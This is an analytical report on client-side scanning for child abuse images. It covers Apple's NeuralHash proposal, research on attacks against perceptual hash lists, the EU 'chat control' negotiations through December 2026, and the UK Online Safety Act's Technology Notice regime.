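1. The method works for any content. A scanner compares numbers, and a protest poster can go on the list as easily as an abuse image.
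2. Users can't read the list, since publishing it would help offenders.
3. Whoever controls the list or the software can extend the search through an ordinary update.
4. Some governments will want to extend it, and they can put pressure on the companies and organisations involved.

If all four are true, only law and company policy keep the search narrow, and users might never notice if either gave way.

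A hash list finds copies of particular pictures, so it could identify everyone who has a banned poster, but not everyone who dislikes the government. Finding those people would take a classifier or a search of text. Abelson and colleagues are not much reassured by this limit, because a software update could extend the scanner from still pictures to text, voice or video.

For the third premise, they point to cases in which someone took over a supplier that users trusted. French and Dutch police got into EncroChat, a messaging service popular with drug dealers, by making its update server send out a doctored version of the app. For decades, American and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption equipment to other governments. A scanner gives attackers more people to bribe, coerce or hack, including the staff who compile the list.

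The fourth premise is a prediction, but Apple had already given way to governments on other matters. It moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company, and in September 2021 it removed a voting app linked to the opposition leader Alexei Navalny from its Russian App Store.

The first two premises also apply to the scanning companies have long done on their own servers. But a user who distrusts a company's list can keep her pictures off its servers or choose an encrypted service. If every phone had a scanner, neither choice would let her avoid scanning.

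### Is it bulk interception?

Abelson and colleagues call client-side scanning "bulk intercept, albeit automated and distributed", meaning that it searches the communications of a whole population, not only those of suspects. They conclude that the law should treat it like wiretapping and forbid it wherever bulk interception is forbidden. They think this is the case in the United States, where the Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches, and in the EU, whose Charter of Fundamental Rights protects privacy.

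They also argue that scanning removes a financial limit on surveillance. The average American wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020. Investigators must generally show a court that other methods won't work, and they must stop listening when a conversation has nothing to do with the crime. The expense of a wiretap discourages the police from tapping people without good reason. Once a scanner is on every phone, searching one more person costs almost nothing.

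Supporters can answer that officers on a wiretap hear innocent conversations, whereas a hash scanner is meant to reveal only matches. If Ana has no listed pictures and no false matches, nobody sees her photographs. This important difference makes "interception" an awkward word for a narrow search. The comparison to interception describes who gets searched much better, because the software examines Ana's pictures even though nobody suspects her of anything.

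Starting the scanner only after a court order would address that point, but Abelson and colleagues object even to a dormant scanner on every phone, because criminals or foreign agencies might find a way to switch it on.

### Whether it "breaks" encryption

Part of the dispute is about what words mean, and Scheffler and Mayer (2023), in *SoK: Content Moderation for End-to-End Encryption*, help settle that part by defining confidentiality. Under their definition, the company relaying a message must be unable to distinguish the encrypted message from random data, even if the company chose the message itself.

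Suppose the company picks two photographs, only one of which is on the list, and Ana's phone sends one of them. With ordinary end-to-end encryption, the company can only guess which one she sent, but if her phone reports every match, the company knows. Scanning therefore does not meet this definition, even though the company never gets Ana's key. Scheffler and Mayer describe such systems as creating an exception to end-to-end encryption for matching content.

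Abelson and colleagues accept that scanning leaves the encryption technically intact, but they consider this irrelevant if software has already searched the message, so their argument doesn't rely on a strict definition.

### A face hidden in a hash

Hash matching can be made to find more than copies of known pictures, although its supporters often say it can't. In *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023) trained a hash that recognised copies as usual, but also recognised one chosen person in photographs that nobody had listed.

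In one hypothetical attack, the attacker supplies the hashing software to messaging companies, perhaps under a government mandate, and can see the pictures it flags. He has photographs of his target and can get a few pictures onto the list of images the software searches for.

The researchers started from a neural network that had won a Facebook competition for recognising altered images. It turns each picture into 256 numbers. They trained it both to match altered copies, much like NeuralHash, and to recognise the target's face. The attacker could then activate the hidden search by adding one picture to the list, and that picture would look like illegal material to anyone who checked it.

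The altered hash identified the target 67% of the time and still detected copies as well as the unaltered one. It did not react to faces in general or recognise other people.

This makes the second purpose hard for an auditor to find. The pictures behind the list all look illegal, the software works properly on altered copies, and nothing unusual happens when she tries it on thousands of faces. She would have to test it with photographs of the target, and she doesn't know who that is. Reading the network wouldn't help much either, since such networks often contain millions of numbers whose purpose is hard to work out.

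The experiment does not show that Apple could have hidden a face search in NeuralHash. The study's network compared lists of 256 numbers and accepted near matches, while Apple required 96 identical bits. Apple's threshold of 30 matches would also have limited such a search. A tourist's phone with the target in the background of one photo would not reach that threshold, but the target's own phone or his mother's might.

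A service could avoid the problem by using PDQ, which follows a published procedure and involves no training. But PDQ is poor at recognising cropped pictures, and someone could hide a second purpose in the trained networks that handle cropping better.

### Photographs of a chosen place

An attacker can also add a second purpose without changing the software. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* gives the example of a room in an art gallery where visitors already take photographs. If the scanner flags these photographs, whoever receives the matches can watch the room almost as if they had installed a camera there. They might also use face recognition to identify people in the background.

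The attack is difficult because no two visitors take the same picture. Rotating an image by only five degrees changes more than 10% of the bits in its hash under both PDQ and NeuralHash. The attacker therefore visits first, takes many photographs and groups their hashes by similarity. For each group, he builds a new hash from the most common value at each bit position.

Suppose three photographs have the hashes 11110010, 10100010 and 10110011. Taking the most common value at each position gives a new hash, 10110010. Any two of the original hashes differ in two bits, but the new hash differs from each of them in only one. It may therefore match pictures that none of the original hashes would have matched.

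The attacker then has to get these hashes onto the list. He alters real abuse images so that they produce the hashes he wants but still look like abuse images, and submits them to the organisation that compiles the list. A human checker would have good reason to accept them. (The researchers used ordinary photographs in place of illegal ones, and tested the method on pictures from Instagram and some they took themselves.)

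The researchers needed to control 5% of the list to reach a surveillance rate of over 40%. On a list of 100,000 entries, that would be 5,000 altered pictures, which would be hard to submit unnoticed. A government agency that regularly supplied the list could probably do it more easily than an outsider. A threshold like Apple's would again help, because few visitors take 30 photographs of one room, but it would give less protection to the people who work there.

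### Two countries must agree

Apple assumed that a child-safety organisation might, by mistake or under coercion, give it a list that included pictures other than child abuse images. To guard against this, Apple required every entry to come from organisations in at least two jurisdictions. If an American list contained entries A, B and C, and a British list contained B, C and D, iPhones would search only for B and C.

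If a government added a political cartoon to its own country's list, phones would not search for it unless another country's list also included it. The drawback is that phones would also not search for abuse images known in only one country.

Two governments could still collude. Abelson and colleagues ask what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted a list. Apple could refuse to work with organisations it distrusted, but then users would be relying on its judgment as well as on the rule. Democracies can collude too, as the United States and Germany did over Crypto AG. International lists can also be abused. Abelson and colleagues note that some authoritarian rulers put rivals on Interpol's wanted list by falsely calling them terrorists.

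The rule also doesn't exclude an abuse image that someone has altered to have the same hash as a lawful picture. If the image circulates widely enough, organisations in two countries may each add its hash in good faith.

Apple's human reviewers would make secret misuse harder, since more people would have to take part. But a government that could force Apple to change the list might also force it to change the reviewers' instructions or lower the threshold.

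### One list for every phone

Apple planned to build the list into the iPhone's operating system, distribute the same version worldwide, and update it only with the operating system. Under this plan, Apple could not give one journalist's phone a special list without giving it to everyone.

A single worldwide list also avoids the question of which country's rules a phone should follow. Abelson and colleagues imagine a scanner whose list depends on location. A Chinese agent could open a free Wi-Fi hotspot near government offices and route its users' traffic through China, so that their phones would search by Chinese rules. A single list prevents this, but it works only for material that nearly every country bans, which is close to true of CSAM but not of extremist content.

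Apple would publish the list's root hash, a short cryptographic fingerprint of the whole encrypted list, so that users could check that they had the common list. Ana could compare it with the root hash in her phone's settings. If someone had changed even one entry in her phone's copy, the two would differ.

Ana could not learn what was on the list from matching root hashes, so Apple also proposed an audit. The child-safety organisations would give the auditor a statement identifying the lists they had sent. Apple would then prove, at a secure site, that it had built the phone's list only from entries those lists shared. The auditor would not need to see the images or the raw hashes.

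Such an audit would show that Apple had used the organisations' lists faithfully, but not that the lists contained only CSAM. Abelson and colleagues also complained that Apple had not specified the process properly or named an auditor.

Ana would also have to trust the software that displayed the root hash. Apple answered that security researchers could inspect the code, but Educated Guesswork noted that this depended on outsiders reverse engineering it, or working out what it does without the source code. The extraction of NeuralHash showed that they can do this, but they would have to repeat the work whenever Apple changed the relevant code.

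### What the public could verify

Cryptography can prove some facts about a secret list without revealing the rest, so Abelson and colleagues go too far when they hold that keeping the list secret is "fundamentally incompatible with accountability". In *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) designed three such checks and describe them as practical and compatible with existing matching systems.

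Under the first method, outside groups, such as a civil liberties organisation, certify that they approve the list, and anyone can verify that they did. This spreads trust more widely, but the groups still need a reliable way to know what the hashes stand for. Even if they had the legal permission needed to look at the original images, they could miss an abuse image that someone had altered so that its hash matched that of a lawful picture.

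The second check proves that a particular lawful picture is not on the list. For example, if a newspaper is worried about a famous photograph of a protest, the service can prove that the photograph's hash is not on the list without revealing any of the entries. This should also expose an abuse image altered to have the same hash as the photograph, because the proof would then fail. But someone has to think of testing the picture, so the check would not help with a leaked document that only a government and one journalist had seen, or with a hidden face search if nobody knew whose face to test.

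The third check is to eventually notify users of false matches. Under Apple's plan, Ana might never have learned that a reviewer had looked at her holiday photos. A later notice would not restore her privacy, but many such notices could alert the public that something was wrong with the list.

Scheffler and colleagues admit that technology alone can't fully settle whether people should trust the list or the software. In their survey, Scheffler and Mayer went further and wrote that systems that disclose users' encrypted content did not yet offer enough assurance to be deployed. Mayer had already helped design one of these systems himself.

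### The defence from British intelligence

Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior technical officials in British intelligence, defended the method in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022). They complained that the debate had concentrated on offenders who share known images, and said the real problem was much more complex. They grouped harms with similar technical characteristics into "harm archetypes" so that people could discuss which techniques suited each group. They found no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many situations, but accepted that it needed more work.

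Abelson and colleagues concluded that no possible design could give law enforcement substantial benefits without undue risk to everyone else. That is a very broad claim to draw from Apple's plan and a set of general principles. It also doesn't cover designs that protect children without giving the police anything, such as a warning that appears only on the child's phone.

But looking beyond known images also makes the safeguards less useful. Two countries can compare their lists of known images and keep only the entries they share, but two grooming classifiers have no entries to compare. A newspaper also can't list every innocent conversation it wants a classifier to ignore. So as the case for scanning to protect children now in danger gets stronger, outsiders find it harder to check what the scanner looks for.

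Ross Anderson, who wrote *Bugs in our Pockets* with thirteen others, replied later that year in *Chat Control or Child Protection?* He welcomed the broader discussion but questioned whether the technology could do what governments wanted, particularly in text messages. He also objected that the debate reflected the concerns of intelligence agencies and software vendors more than those of children at risk of violence. He argued that protecting these children required local police, social workers and teachers, and that it was magical thinking to suppose artificial intelligence could replace them.

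According to an estimate in *Bugs in our Pockets*, only 1% to 2% of child-welfare cases involve a child at imminent risk of serious harm, and many of the others need more sensitive handling than a police report. This supports Anderson's emphasis on local services. But a social worker is unlikely to find a man who trades abuse images with strangers abroad. Anderson's reply is therefore a good argument against relying on scanning as the main way to protect children, but a weaker one against using it to find people who share known images.

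### Has the search widened before?

Past misuse is some evidence of whether governments and courts would extend a scanner, and the clearest example comes from China. In 2009, the Chinese government ordered PC makers to supply a program called Green Dam with every computer sold in the country. The authorities presented it as a pornography filter, but according to Abelson and colleagues it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement, and reported them. The program was so badly written that any website a user visited could take control of the computer.

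In Britain, a court openly extended a child-protection system to cover film piracy. The telephone company BT had built a filter called Cleanfeed to block child abuse pages listed by the Internet Watch Foundation. In 2011, film studios persuaded the High Court to order BT to use the same technology against Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. The order left the foundation's list unchanged, and it was easier to carry out because the filter already existed.

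Hash matching has spread in a similar way. Scheffler and Mayer report that people have used or proposed it for terrorist content, misinformation and suspicious web links. When Kulshrestha and Mayer presented a system for encrypted messages in *Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication* (2021), they named extremist content as well as CSAM. The EU also discussed terrorism and organised crime in its early plans for scanning. A service can add another list for such material, so nobody has to tamper with a list of abuse images.

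Courts can restrain governments, but doing so may take years. In 2006 the EU adopted a directive requiring companies to keep records of everyone's communications, and the EU's highest court struck it down only in 2014.

Abelson and colleagues cite no case in which someone secretly added political pictures to a list of CSAM hashes. That is only modestly reassuring, because outsiders can't read the lists. But companies have used these lists for many years, and their reviewers have seen many of the matches. In countries with a free press, a large political search would probably have come to light by now.

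In a democracy, legislators or courts are more likely to expand the search openly to other kinds of illegal material. Few people would object if it covered intimate pictures shared without consent, but many more would object to a search for extremist material, because the government of the day would help decide what counts as extremist.

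## The EU proposal to order scanning

On 11 May 2022, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed letting authorities order companies to search their users' content for child sexual abuse. Unlike Apple, which could drop its scanner when criticism mounted, a company under such an order would have to keep scanning. The proposal, COM(2022) 209, which critics call "chat control", needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments vote. In early December 2026, they were still negotiating.

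### From risk assessment to detection order

Under the proposal, according to Mondaq, a messaging service would first assess the risk that people might use it to share CSAM or groom children. It would then have to reduce that risk by proportionate means, such as age checks or parental controls. If these were not enough, a national authority could ask a court or an independent administrative body for a detection order requiring the company to install scanning technology.

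According to European Sources Online's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down rules*, a new EU Centre would run databases of "indicators" of abuse, and companies under an order would have to use them in their searches. One public body would then be responsible for the databases, though ordinary users still could not check what they contained.

As safeguards, the Commission's proposal limited each order to 24 months for CSAM and 12 months for grooming. Orders had to be targeted and rely on the least intrusive technology available, and companies and users could appeal against them.

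The time limits do not restrict how many people a search covers, and a "targeted" search could include people who were not suspects. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) describes the Commission's plan as a duty to search all users' content. Ana's photographs would be scanned because she used a risky service, regardless of what she had done.

### Why an order meant scanning on the device

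Suppose a court orders an end-to-end encrypted service to find known CSAM. The company's server can't read the pictures users send, so the company has to search for CSAM on their phones unless it gives up end-to-end encryption or leaves the EU.

Client-side scanning was the only method that could do the job and leave the encryption in place. An order to an encrypted service therefore amounted to an order for client-side scanning, even if the company could choose the technology. The rule about using the least intrusive technology would not have changed this, because it helps only when there are several methods to choose from.

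### Parliament and the governments

On 22 November 2023, the European Parliament settled on a position that excluded end-to-end encrypted communications from detection orders. It also wanted orders to be used only as a last resort, with a judicial authority approving each one.

The governments took two years longer. A different member state chairs the Council every six months, and successive chairs looked for a compromise. Agence Europe's *Withdrawal of child sexual abuse material online* describes the attempt by Spain, which held the chair in late 2023. Spain's text kept detection orders as a last resort and stated that nothing in the law should be read as prohibiting or limiting encryption. A court might still have found client-side scanning compatible with that text, because a client-side scanner doesn't literally prohibit or limit encryption.

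Later drafts limited the orders to high-risk services, or allowed scanning on the device only if the user consented. Under a version that Belgium proposed in 2024, users who refused could still send text but not pictures, videos or links. This is a weak form of consent, since few people would want a messaging app that can't send photographs. An offender could also avoid the scan by refusing and sending his pictures through another app. The idea never won enough support among EU governments.

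On 30 October 2025, Denmark, which then held the Council presidency, conceded that the search for a balanced compromise had failed. According to Mondaq, governments remained worried about fundamental rights, cybersecurity and the reliability of the technology. Denmark proposed removing mandatory scanning orders from the text and permanently extending a temporary exemption that let companies scan voluntarily. On 26 November, the Council approved a negotiating mandate that did not include mandatory scanning.

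Some opponents expected that services would be pressured to scan instead of ordered to. *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) quotes an article arguing that the new text would reward or penalise services according to whether they scanned "voluntarily". Tsai wondered whether Apple's nudity warning for children would satisfy the rules. A reader replied that it would not, because the warning protects children from nudity but does nothing to catch adults who share CSAM.

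By 2026, Parliament wanted to force companies to search, but only the content of suspects, while the governments wanted to let companies search everyone's content voluntarily. Meister reports that governments doubted whether Parliament's plan was practical, because the police can already demand a suspect's data from a company and examine it themselves.

### The legal objections

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private communications and personal data, and also requires authorities to put children's interests first. Courts normally balance such rights against each other, but no law may destroy the essence of a right, however good its purpose.

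In their joint opinion of 2022, Europe's data protection authorities warned that general and indiscriminate access to the content of communications risked doing that. In 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, also found that the definition of "reasonable grounds for suspicion" in Parliament's version did not by itself guarantee that orders would stay targeted.

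In April 2023, the Council's own Legal Service questioned whether detection orders for private communications were lawful. According to Meister, its lawyers also objected to a 2026 draft that made scanning voluntary, because it still involved a general search of people's communications. They saw no problem with voluntary scanning of public content. Their reasoning seems sound, because Ana's position is the same whether a court or a company decides to search her messages.

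Critics also rely on judgments of the EU's Court of Justice against laws that made companies keep records of everyone's communications. The court allows such general retention only in exceptional circumstances, such as a serious and present threat to national security. Those cases concerned metadata, while scanning examines content, which is usually more sensitive. But retention laws require companies to keep data about everybody for months, whereas a hash scanner doesn't have to keep data about pictures that don't match. The judgments are a serious obstacle to a general scanning order, but they don't settle whether one would be lawful.

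The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, addressed encryption more directly in *Podchasov v. Russia* in February 2024. Russia's security service had ordered the messaging company Telegram to provide information to help decrypt the messages of six terrorism suspects. Telegram refused, saying it could not do this for its end-to-end encrypted chats without weakening the encryption for everyone. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, complained that the order threatened his privacy too.

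The court agreed with him. It accepted that criminals use encryption, but held that requiring a company to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate if the company could comply only by weakening protection for all users. The judgment also matters for EU law, because the EU's Charter must give at least as much protection as the human rights convention that this court applies.

It is debatable whether the ruling covers client-side scanning. Supporters can argue that scanning does not require handing over encryption keys, and the court noted calls for alternatives to decryption that would not weaken protective mechanisms. But the court's main concern was that a measure aimed at a few people would affect everyone, and this applies to a scanner on every phone at least as much as to Russia's order.

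### The interim rules lapse

While the permanent law was stalled, companies scanned under temporary rules. The EU's ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of messages, so companies need an exemption to search them. The EU created one in 2021 for messaging, webmail and internet telephone services, and in 2024 extended it until 3 April 2026.

The Commission proposed a further extension to April 2028, and the governments accepted it unchanged. Parliament wanted the exemption to end on 3 August 2027, according to its *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*. It also wanted tighter limits, so that companies could search for new material or grooming only after a user, a trusted organisation or an authority had reported a specific case. Parliament also insisted on excluding end-to-end encrypted messages. The Brussels Times reported that most governments thought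 these limits would make the rules ineffective.

Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* reports that the talks collapsed on 16 March 2026. Parliament then voted down the extension, by 307 to 306 on 20 March according to Mondaq. That date appears to be wrong, since Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations* puts the final vote on 26 March, as Parliament had scheduled. The one-vote margin may also belong to a different decision. In an update to his post, Tsai quotes Breyer as saying that Parliament rejected the automated assessment of unknown material by one vote before it went on to the rest.

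The exemption expired, but accounts differ on whether companies then stopped voluntary detection. The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to reinstate temporary rules for detecting child abuse online*, a report on the Council's July announcement, says it stopped in April. Meister wrote in June that some large companies were continuing it, and linked to a statement by Google.

### The July vote and the new regulation

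On 18 June, Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, told EU leaders that it was time to move forward on interim rules. This angered opponents because Parliament had instructed her in March to convey its rejection of the proposal and ask the Commission to withdraw it. The governments instead adopted the extension as their formal position and sent it back to Parliament for a second reading.

Press accounts of the 9 July vote seem to contradict each other. Mondaq reports that 311 members voted against, 228 voted in favour and 92 abstained, and that the Council restored the rules without Parliament's consent. bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"*, which carries a German Press Agency report, reports that Parliament had voted in favour.

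The procedure explains most of the difference. At a second reading, Parliament can stop the Council's text only with an absolute majority of its members, 361 of 720. By Mondaq's figures, opponents outnumbered supporters but were 50 votes short. Parliament's record lists a legislative resolution among the texts it adopted that day, *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026). The joint text that followed on 22 July, *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), cites Article 294(8) of the EU treaty, which covers the Council's response to Parliament's second-reading amendments. So Parliament did not reject the law, as Mondaq's account implies, but amended it, and the Council accepted the amendments.

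The most important amendment excluded end-to-end encrypted communications, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*. Amendments at this stage also need an absolute majority, so at least 361 members must have supported it. By Mondaq's count, that is more than voted either for or against the rules as a whole, so members who disagreed about scanning ordinary messages evidently agreed to exclude encrypted ones.

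The result was Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, dated 24 July 2026, which lets companies scan until 3 April 2028 but does not require them to. According to bluewin, EU rules require a person to confirm a suspected case before the company passes it to the authorities.

Until April, the exemption allowed companies to check messages on the device before encrypting them, bluewin reports. The most important change for client-side scanning is that the new exemption also protects messages that a device has yet to encrypt. If it protected only encrypted messages, a company could argue that a scanner on Ana's phone checked only an unencrypted photograph.

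### The case for covering encrypted messages

Police and child-protection groups considered the lapse dangerous. Catherine De Bolle, Europol's executive director, expressed grave concern on the day of the March vote and stressed how much investigators depend on material from the platforms. Germany's chancellor, interior minister and Federal Criminal Police Office also complained that scanning no longer had a legal basis.

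These complaints were about scanning in general, but the argument also applies to encrypted messages. If companies may search only messages that they can read, an offender can avoid the search by choosing an encrypted app. Each service that switches to end-to-end encryption also takes its users' messages out of the exemption's reach, even if it had previously sent the police thousands of useful reports.

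Supporters also have a good answer to Parliament's demand that suspicion come before scanning. People who trade abuse images rarely have reason to report each other, so the police may not suspect them until a scanner finds a match. Hannah Swirsky of the Internet Watch Foundation told TechRadar that limiting detection to individual suspects would be a mistake, given the scale of the problem. The foundation also says that matching known images is effective, already in use and compatible with privacy. However, most experience with matching comes from companies' servers, not phones.

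France and Hungary have pressed harder than other governments for wide powers. Meister quotes a classified German record from June in which both asked for the broadest possible scope, especially for voluntary detection, and France said it had no room to negotiate. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* describes a German diplomatic cable of 18 November in which France presented the removal of encrypted content as a concession to Parliament. Neither France nor Hungary would accept a law that left out grooming. At least nine countries wanted companies to be free to search for known material, new material and grooming.

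Other arguments in the cable have little to do with encryption. Spain's representative said that campaigners had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. If outsiders could find those videos, end-to-end encryption did not keep the company from removing them. The Commission's representative said that legal uncertainty stopped some companies from searching at scale, which a permanent exemption for readable messages would address.

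A coalition of child rights advocates, quoted by the children's network Eurochild in December 2025, also asked for a permanent legal basis for voluntary detection of every form of abuse, including grooming. This would go much further than matching known images. If detection also had access to encrypted messages, a grooming classifier would run on private conversations, and this kind of search has the weakest evidence of accuracy.

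### The permanent law in December 2026

Negotiators from the Commission, Parliament and Council meet in sessions called trilogues to merge their versions of a law. In a draft of 26 May 2026, they recorded a provisional agreement to exclude encrypted content from the permanent regulation. Meister said this would be a great success if it held, because it should also rule out client-side scanning.

At the sixth trilogue, on 29 September, negotiators agreed on the tasks of the EU Centre but not on private messages. *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026) describes one compromise, under which orders would cover "specific parts" of a service or, where possible, individual users. The wording is broad, since one part of a service could be its entire chat function. The Council also wanted companies to keep finding as much abuse material as they did under voluntary scanning, which might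 not be possible if they searched only suspects.

By November the talks had nearly stalled. Ireland, which held the Presidency, had reached compromises with Parliament's lead negotiator, Javier Zarzalejos, but the other political groups' negotiators refused to support them. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reports that Ireland considered going to those groups' leaders instead, though the Presidency denied having contacted them. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, said Parliament was being firm because any text that permitted mass surveillance would fail in court.

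An Irish paper dated 27 November then offered Parliament the detection orders it wanted and proposed making the voluntary exemption permanent. According to Head Topics' *Chat scanning*, a summary of a heise online report, the orders would apply to individual users or specific parts of a service and cover both known and new material. Negotiators would consider grooming later. Konstantin Macher of Digitale Gesellschaft, a German digital rights group, objected that adding targeted searches to mass surveillance was not a compromise between the two.

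The Irish draft may also have reopened the question of encryption. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports a warning from the German bar association that the draft would remove the explicit protection of end-to-end encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The association thinks this could allow companies to scan on the device. Its concern is reasonable, since the old interim rules had no such protection and did allow it. But removing the clause may make little difference if the general exclusion agreed in May survives elsewhere in the law.

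The member states' ambassadors discussed the negotiating mandate on 2 December, and the Irish Presidency hoped to conclude the talks at a trilogue on 8 December. Reuter wrote on 2 December that success was far from certain. Without a deal, Regulation 2026/1881 stays in force until April 2028, and its exemption for voluntary scanning does not cover end-to-end encrypted messages.

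## The UK power to require scanning technology

Britain already has a power like the one EU lawmakers have argued over since 2022. Section 121 of the Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom order a company to search for child abuse content, even in private messages, and makes no exception for end-to-end encryption. Ofcom calls such an order a Technology Notice. But Ofcom can only make a company use products that Ofcom has accredited, and by mid-November 2026 it had not announced any accreditation.

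### From accuracy standards to a notice

The procedure has five steps, according to Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026):

1. Ofcom advises the responsible minister on minimum standards of accuracy. The minister decides what the standards will be and publishes them.
2. Ofcom, or someone it appoints, accredits products that meet the standards.
3. When Ofcom is considering a notice for a particular service, it appoints an expert to report on whether to issue one and what to require.
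4. Ofcom sends the company a warning notice, and the company can respond.
5. Ofcom issues the notice if it considers this necessary and proportionate.

CSEA (child sexual exploitation and abuse) is a wider category than CSAM. It includes grooming, links to abuse material and manuals for abusers, so a notice could require more than matching known images.

Before the last step, Ofcom must consider the type of service and its users, how common the content is on the service, how much harm it does and what the company already does about it. If Ofcom wants the company to use accredited technology, it must also consider the effect on free expression, the risk of breaking privacy law and the danger to journalists' sources. It must also consider whether something less intrusive would significantly reduce the amount of the content.

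Ofcom can issue the order itself, whereas the authorities in the EU proposal would have to ask a court or another independent body for it. A company that disagrees can appeal.

### What a notice can demand

A notice can require a company to use accredited technology, either to find content and quickly take it down or to prevent people from encountering it. For CSEA content, it can instead require the company to use its "best endeavours" to develop or obtain technology that meets the minimum standards. This generally means the company must make a serious effort but need not succeed.

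The power to require development matters most for encrypted services. If no accredited product works in an encrypted app, Ofcom can order the company to try to build one. Ofcom must take the company's size and the state of the technology into account when it sets deadlines. But its specific duty to consider free expression, privacy law and journalists' sources applies only when it wants a company to use accredited technology. If a company is ordered to develop technology instead, users would have to rely on Ofcom's general duty to respect human rights.

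A company required to use accredited technology must also make whatever changes to its service the technology needs to work effectively, although the Act's explanatory notes add that the changes must be proportionate. In an encrypted app, this could mean adding a scanner. Ofcom believes it could also specify which databases the company must use, which would give the regulator some control over what the scanner searches for. The requirement can last up to 36 months, a year longer than the limit the European Commission proposed for CSAM.

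A notice can impose requirements on a service only as it operates in the UK or affects UK users. This limit would be hard to apply to messages that cross borders. If Ana lives in Leeds and Ben in Lisbon, a scanner on her phone would check the photos she sends him, and perhaps the ones he sends her.

### Private and public content

Ofcom can require a company to search private messages for CSEA content, but it can require a search for terrorism content only in what users communicate publicly.

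Encrypted content may still count as public. To decide whether content is public, Ofcom considers how many people in the UK can access it, what restrictions apply and how easily people can forward it. An end-to-end encrypted group that thousands of people can join through an open link might therefore count as public.

Ofcom also publishes codes of practice that recommend how companies can meet their duties under the Act. A company that follows a code counts as complying, but it may take other measures if it explains how those measures meet its duties. The codes cannot recommend using "proactive technology", such as automated tools for identifying content, to analyse private content or its metadata. The first codes on illegal content, in force since 17 March 2025, recommend hash matching for known CSAM on certain services, but only in public content. If Ana sends Ben a photograph privately,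 only a notice can require the company to scan it.

This limit helps explain an exchange in TechRadar's *Ofcom wants to double down on file monitoring in 2026*. Ofcom said that its plans for more hash matching did not involve recommending that services break end-to-end encryption. Robin Wilton of the Internet Society, which campaigns for an open and secure internet, took this to suggest that a service would have to scan files before encrypting them. If the plans concern the codes, his point can apply only to encrypted content that counts as public, such as posts in a large open group.

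### The dispute of 2023

Before the power became law, two major messaging services said they would not weaken their encryption to comply with it. In February 2023, Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, said the service would leave Britain instead. The following month, Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, said his company would sooner be blocked there.

On 6 September, the minister Lord Parkinson told the House of Lords that Ofcom could issue a notice only if it was technically feasible and the technology had met the accuracy standards. Newspapers reported this as a retreat, but the government denied that its policy had changed. The power stayed in the bill, which became law in October.

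Despite his assurance about feasibility, the Act does not require Ofcom to consider technical feasibility, as Ofcom itself notes. Ofcom has committed to doing so in its own guidance. It must have regard to this guidance but can also revise it, so companies have less protection than if Parliament had written the condition into the law.

The assurance also left the main disagreement unresolved. Apple had shown that software can check a photograph before encryption. Signal and WhatsApp objected to what such software would do to their users' privacy, which a test of technical feasibility need not address.

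### An audit without mandatory independent tests

In December 2024, Ofcom proposed in its *Technology notices consultation* an audit of every product against four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. Ofcom also asked whether products that passed should face independent performance testing. On 8 May 2026, it published its final guidance and its advice to the minister. It recommended the audit but rejected mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026).

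In the audit, a developer would give Ofcom evidence about the product:

- Technical performance covers the developer's test results, including the false positive rate, and the quality of the test data.
- Fairness includes whether people can interpret the tool's decisions.
- Robustness covers secure development and reliable operation on different services and devices and under heavy demand.
- Maintainability covers plans for keeping the product accurate as it changes and as the content it examines changes.

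The developers would choose their own test data. The National Crime Agency (NCA), which leads the British police response to serious and organised crime, wanted the tests to specify the ratio of illegal to innocent material. It also suggested that testing every product on the same data, including real CSAM, would build trust. These requests were sensible because the share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how rare the forbidden content is.

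Ofcom replied that even if it specified the data, it could not easily tell whether developers had run the tests honestly. This seems a better argument for independent testing than against it. Independent testing would be difficult, though, because someone would have to supply and store the illegal images lawfully, as the NCA pointed out.

Ofcom can still consider independent testing before it issues a notice, to find out whether a product suits the service. This could be more informative than testing at the accreditation stage, because Ofcom would know what kind of content the product had to examine. But Ofcom has committed only to considering whether such a test is appropriate.

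Cyacomb, a company that makes detection tools, argued that Ofcom could accredit hash matching in general. Ofcom disagreed, noting that the Act lets the codes recommend a "kind of" technology but doesn't use those words in section 121. It will therefore assess individual products, so approval of one hash-matching tool would not cover a competitor's. This seems safer, given how differently PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash behaved in researchers' tests.

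Ofcom's advice does not bind the minister. Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks regulation around the world, listed the standards as under deliberation on 8 May 2026, the day Ofcom gave its advice. Ofcom can't accredit any product until the minister publishes the standards, and it can't issue a notice requiring a company to use a product that hasn't been accredited.

### Encryption left until the notice

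Several respondents to the consultation wanted Ofcom to resolve concerns about encryption before accrediting any technology. X, the social media company, argued that nobody could scan for specific content on an end-to-end encrypted service without compromising the encryption. Another respondent wanted Ofcom to automatically reject any technology that would undermine encryption. Campaigners organised by the Open Rights Group asked Ofcom to assess the new risks that scanning itself would create, including attacks that rebuild pictures from their hashes.

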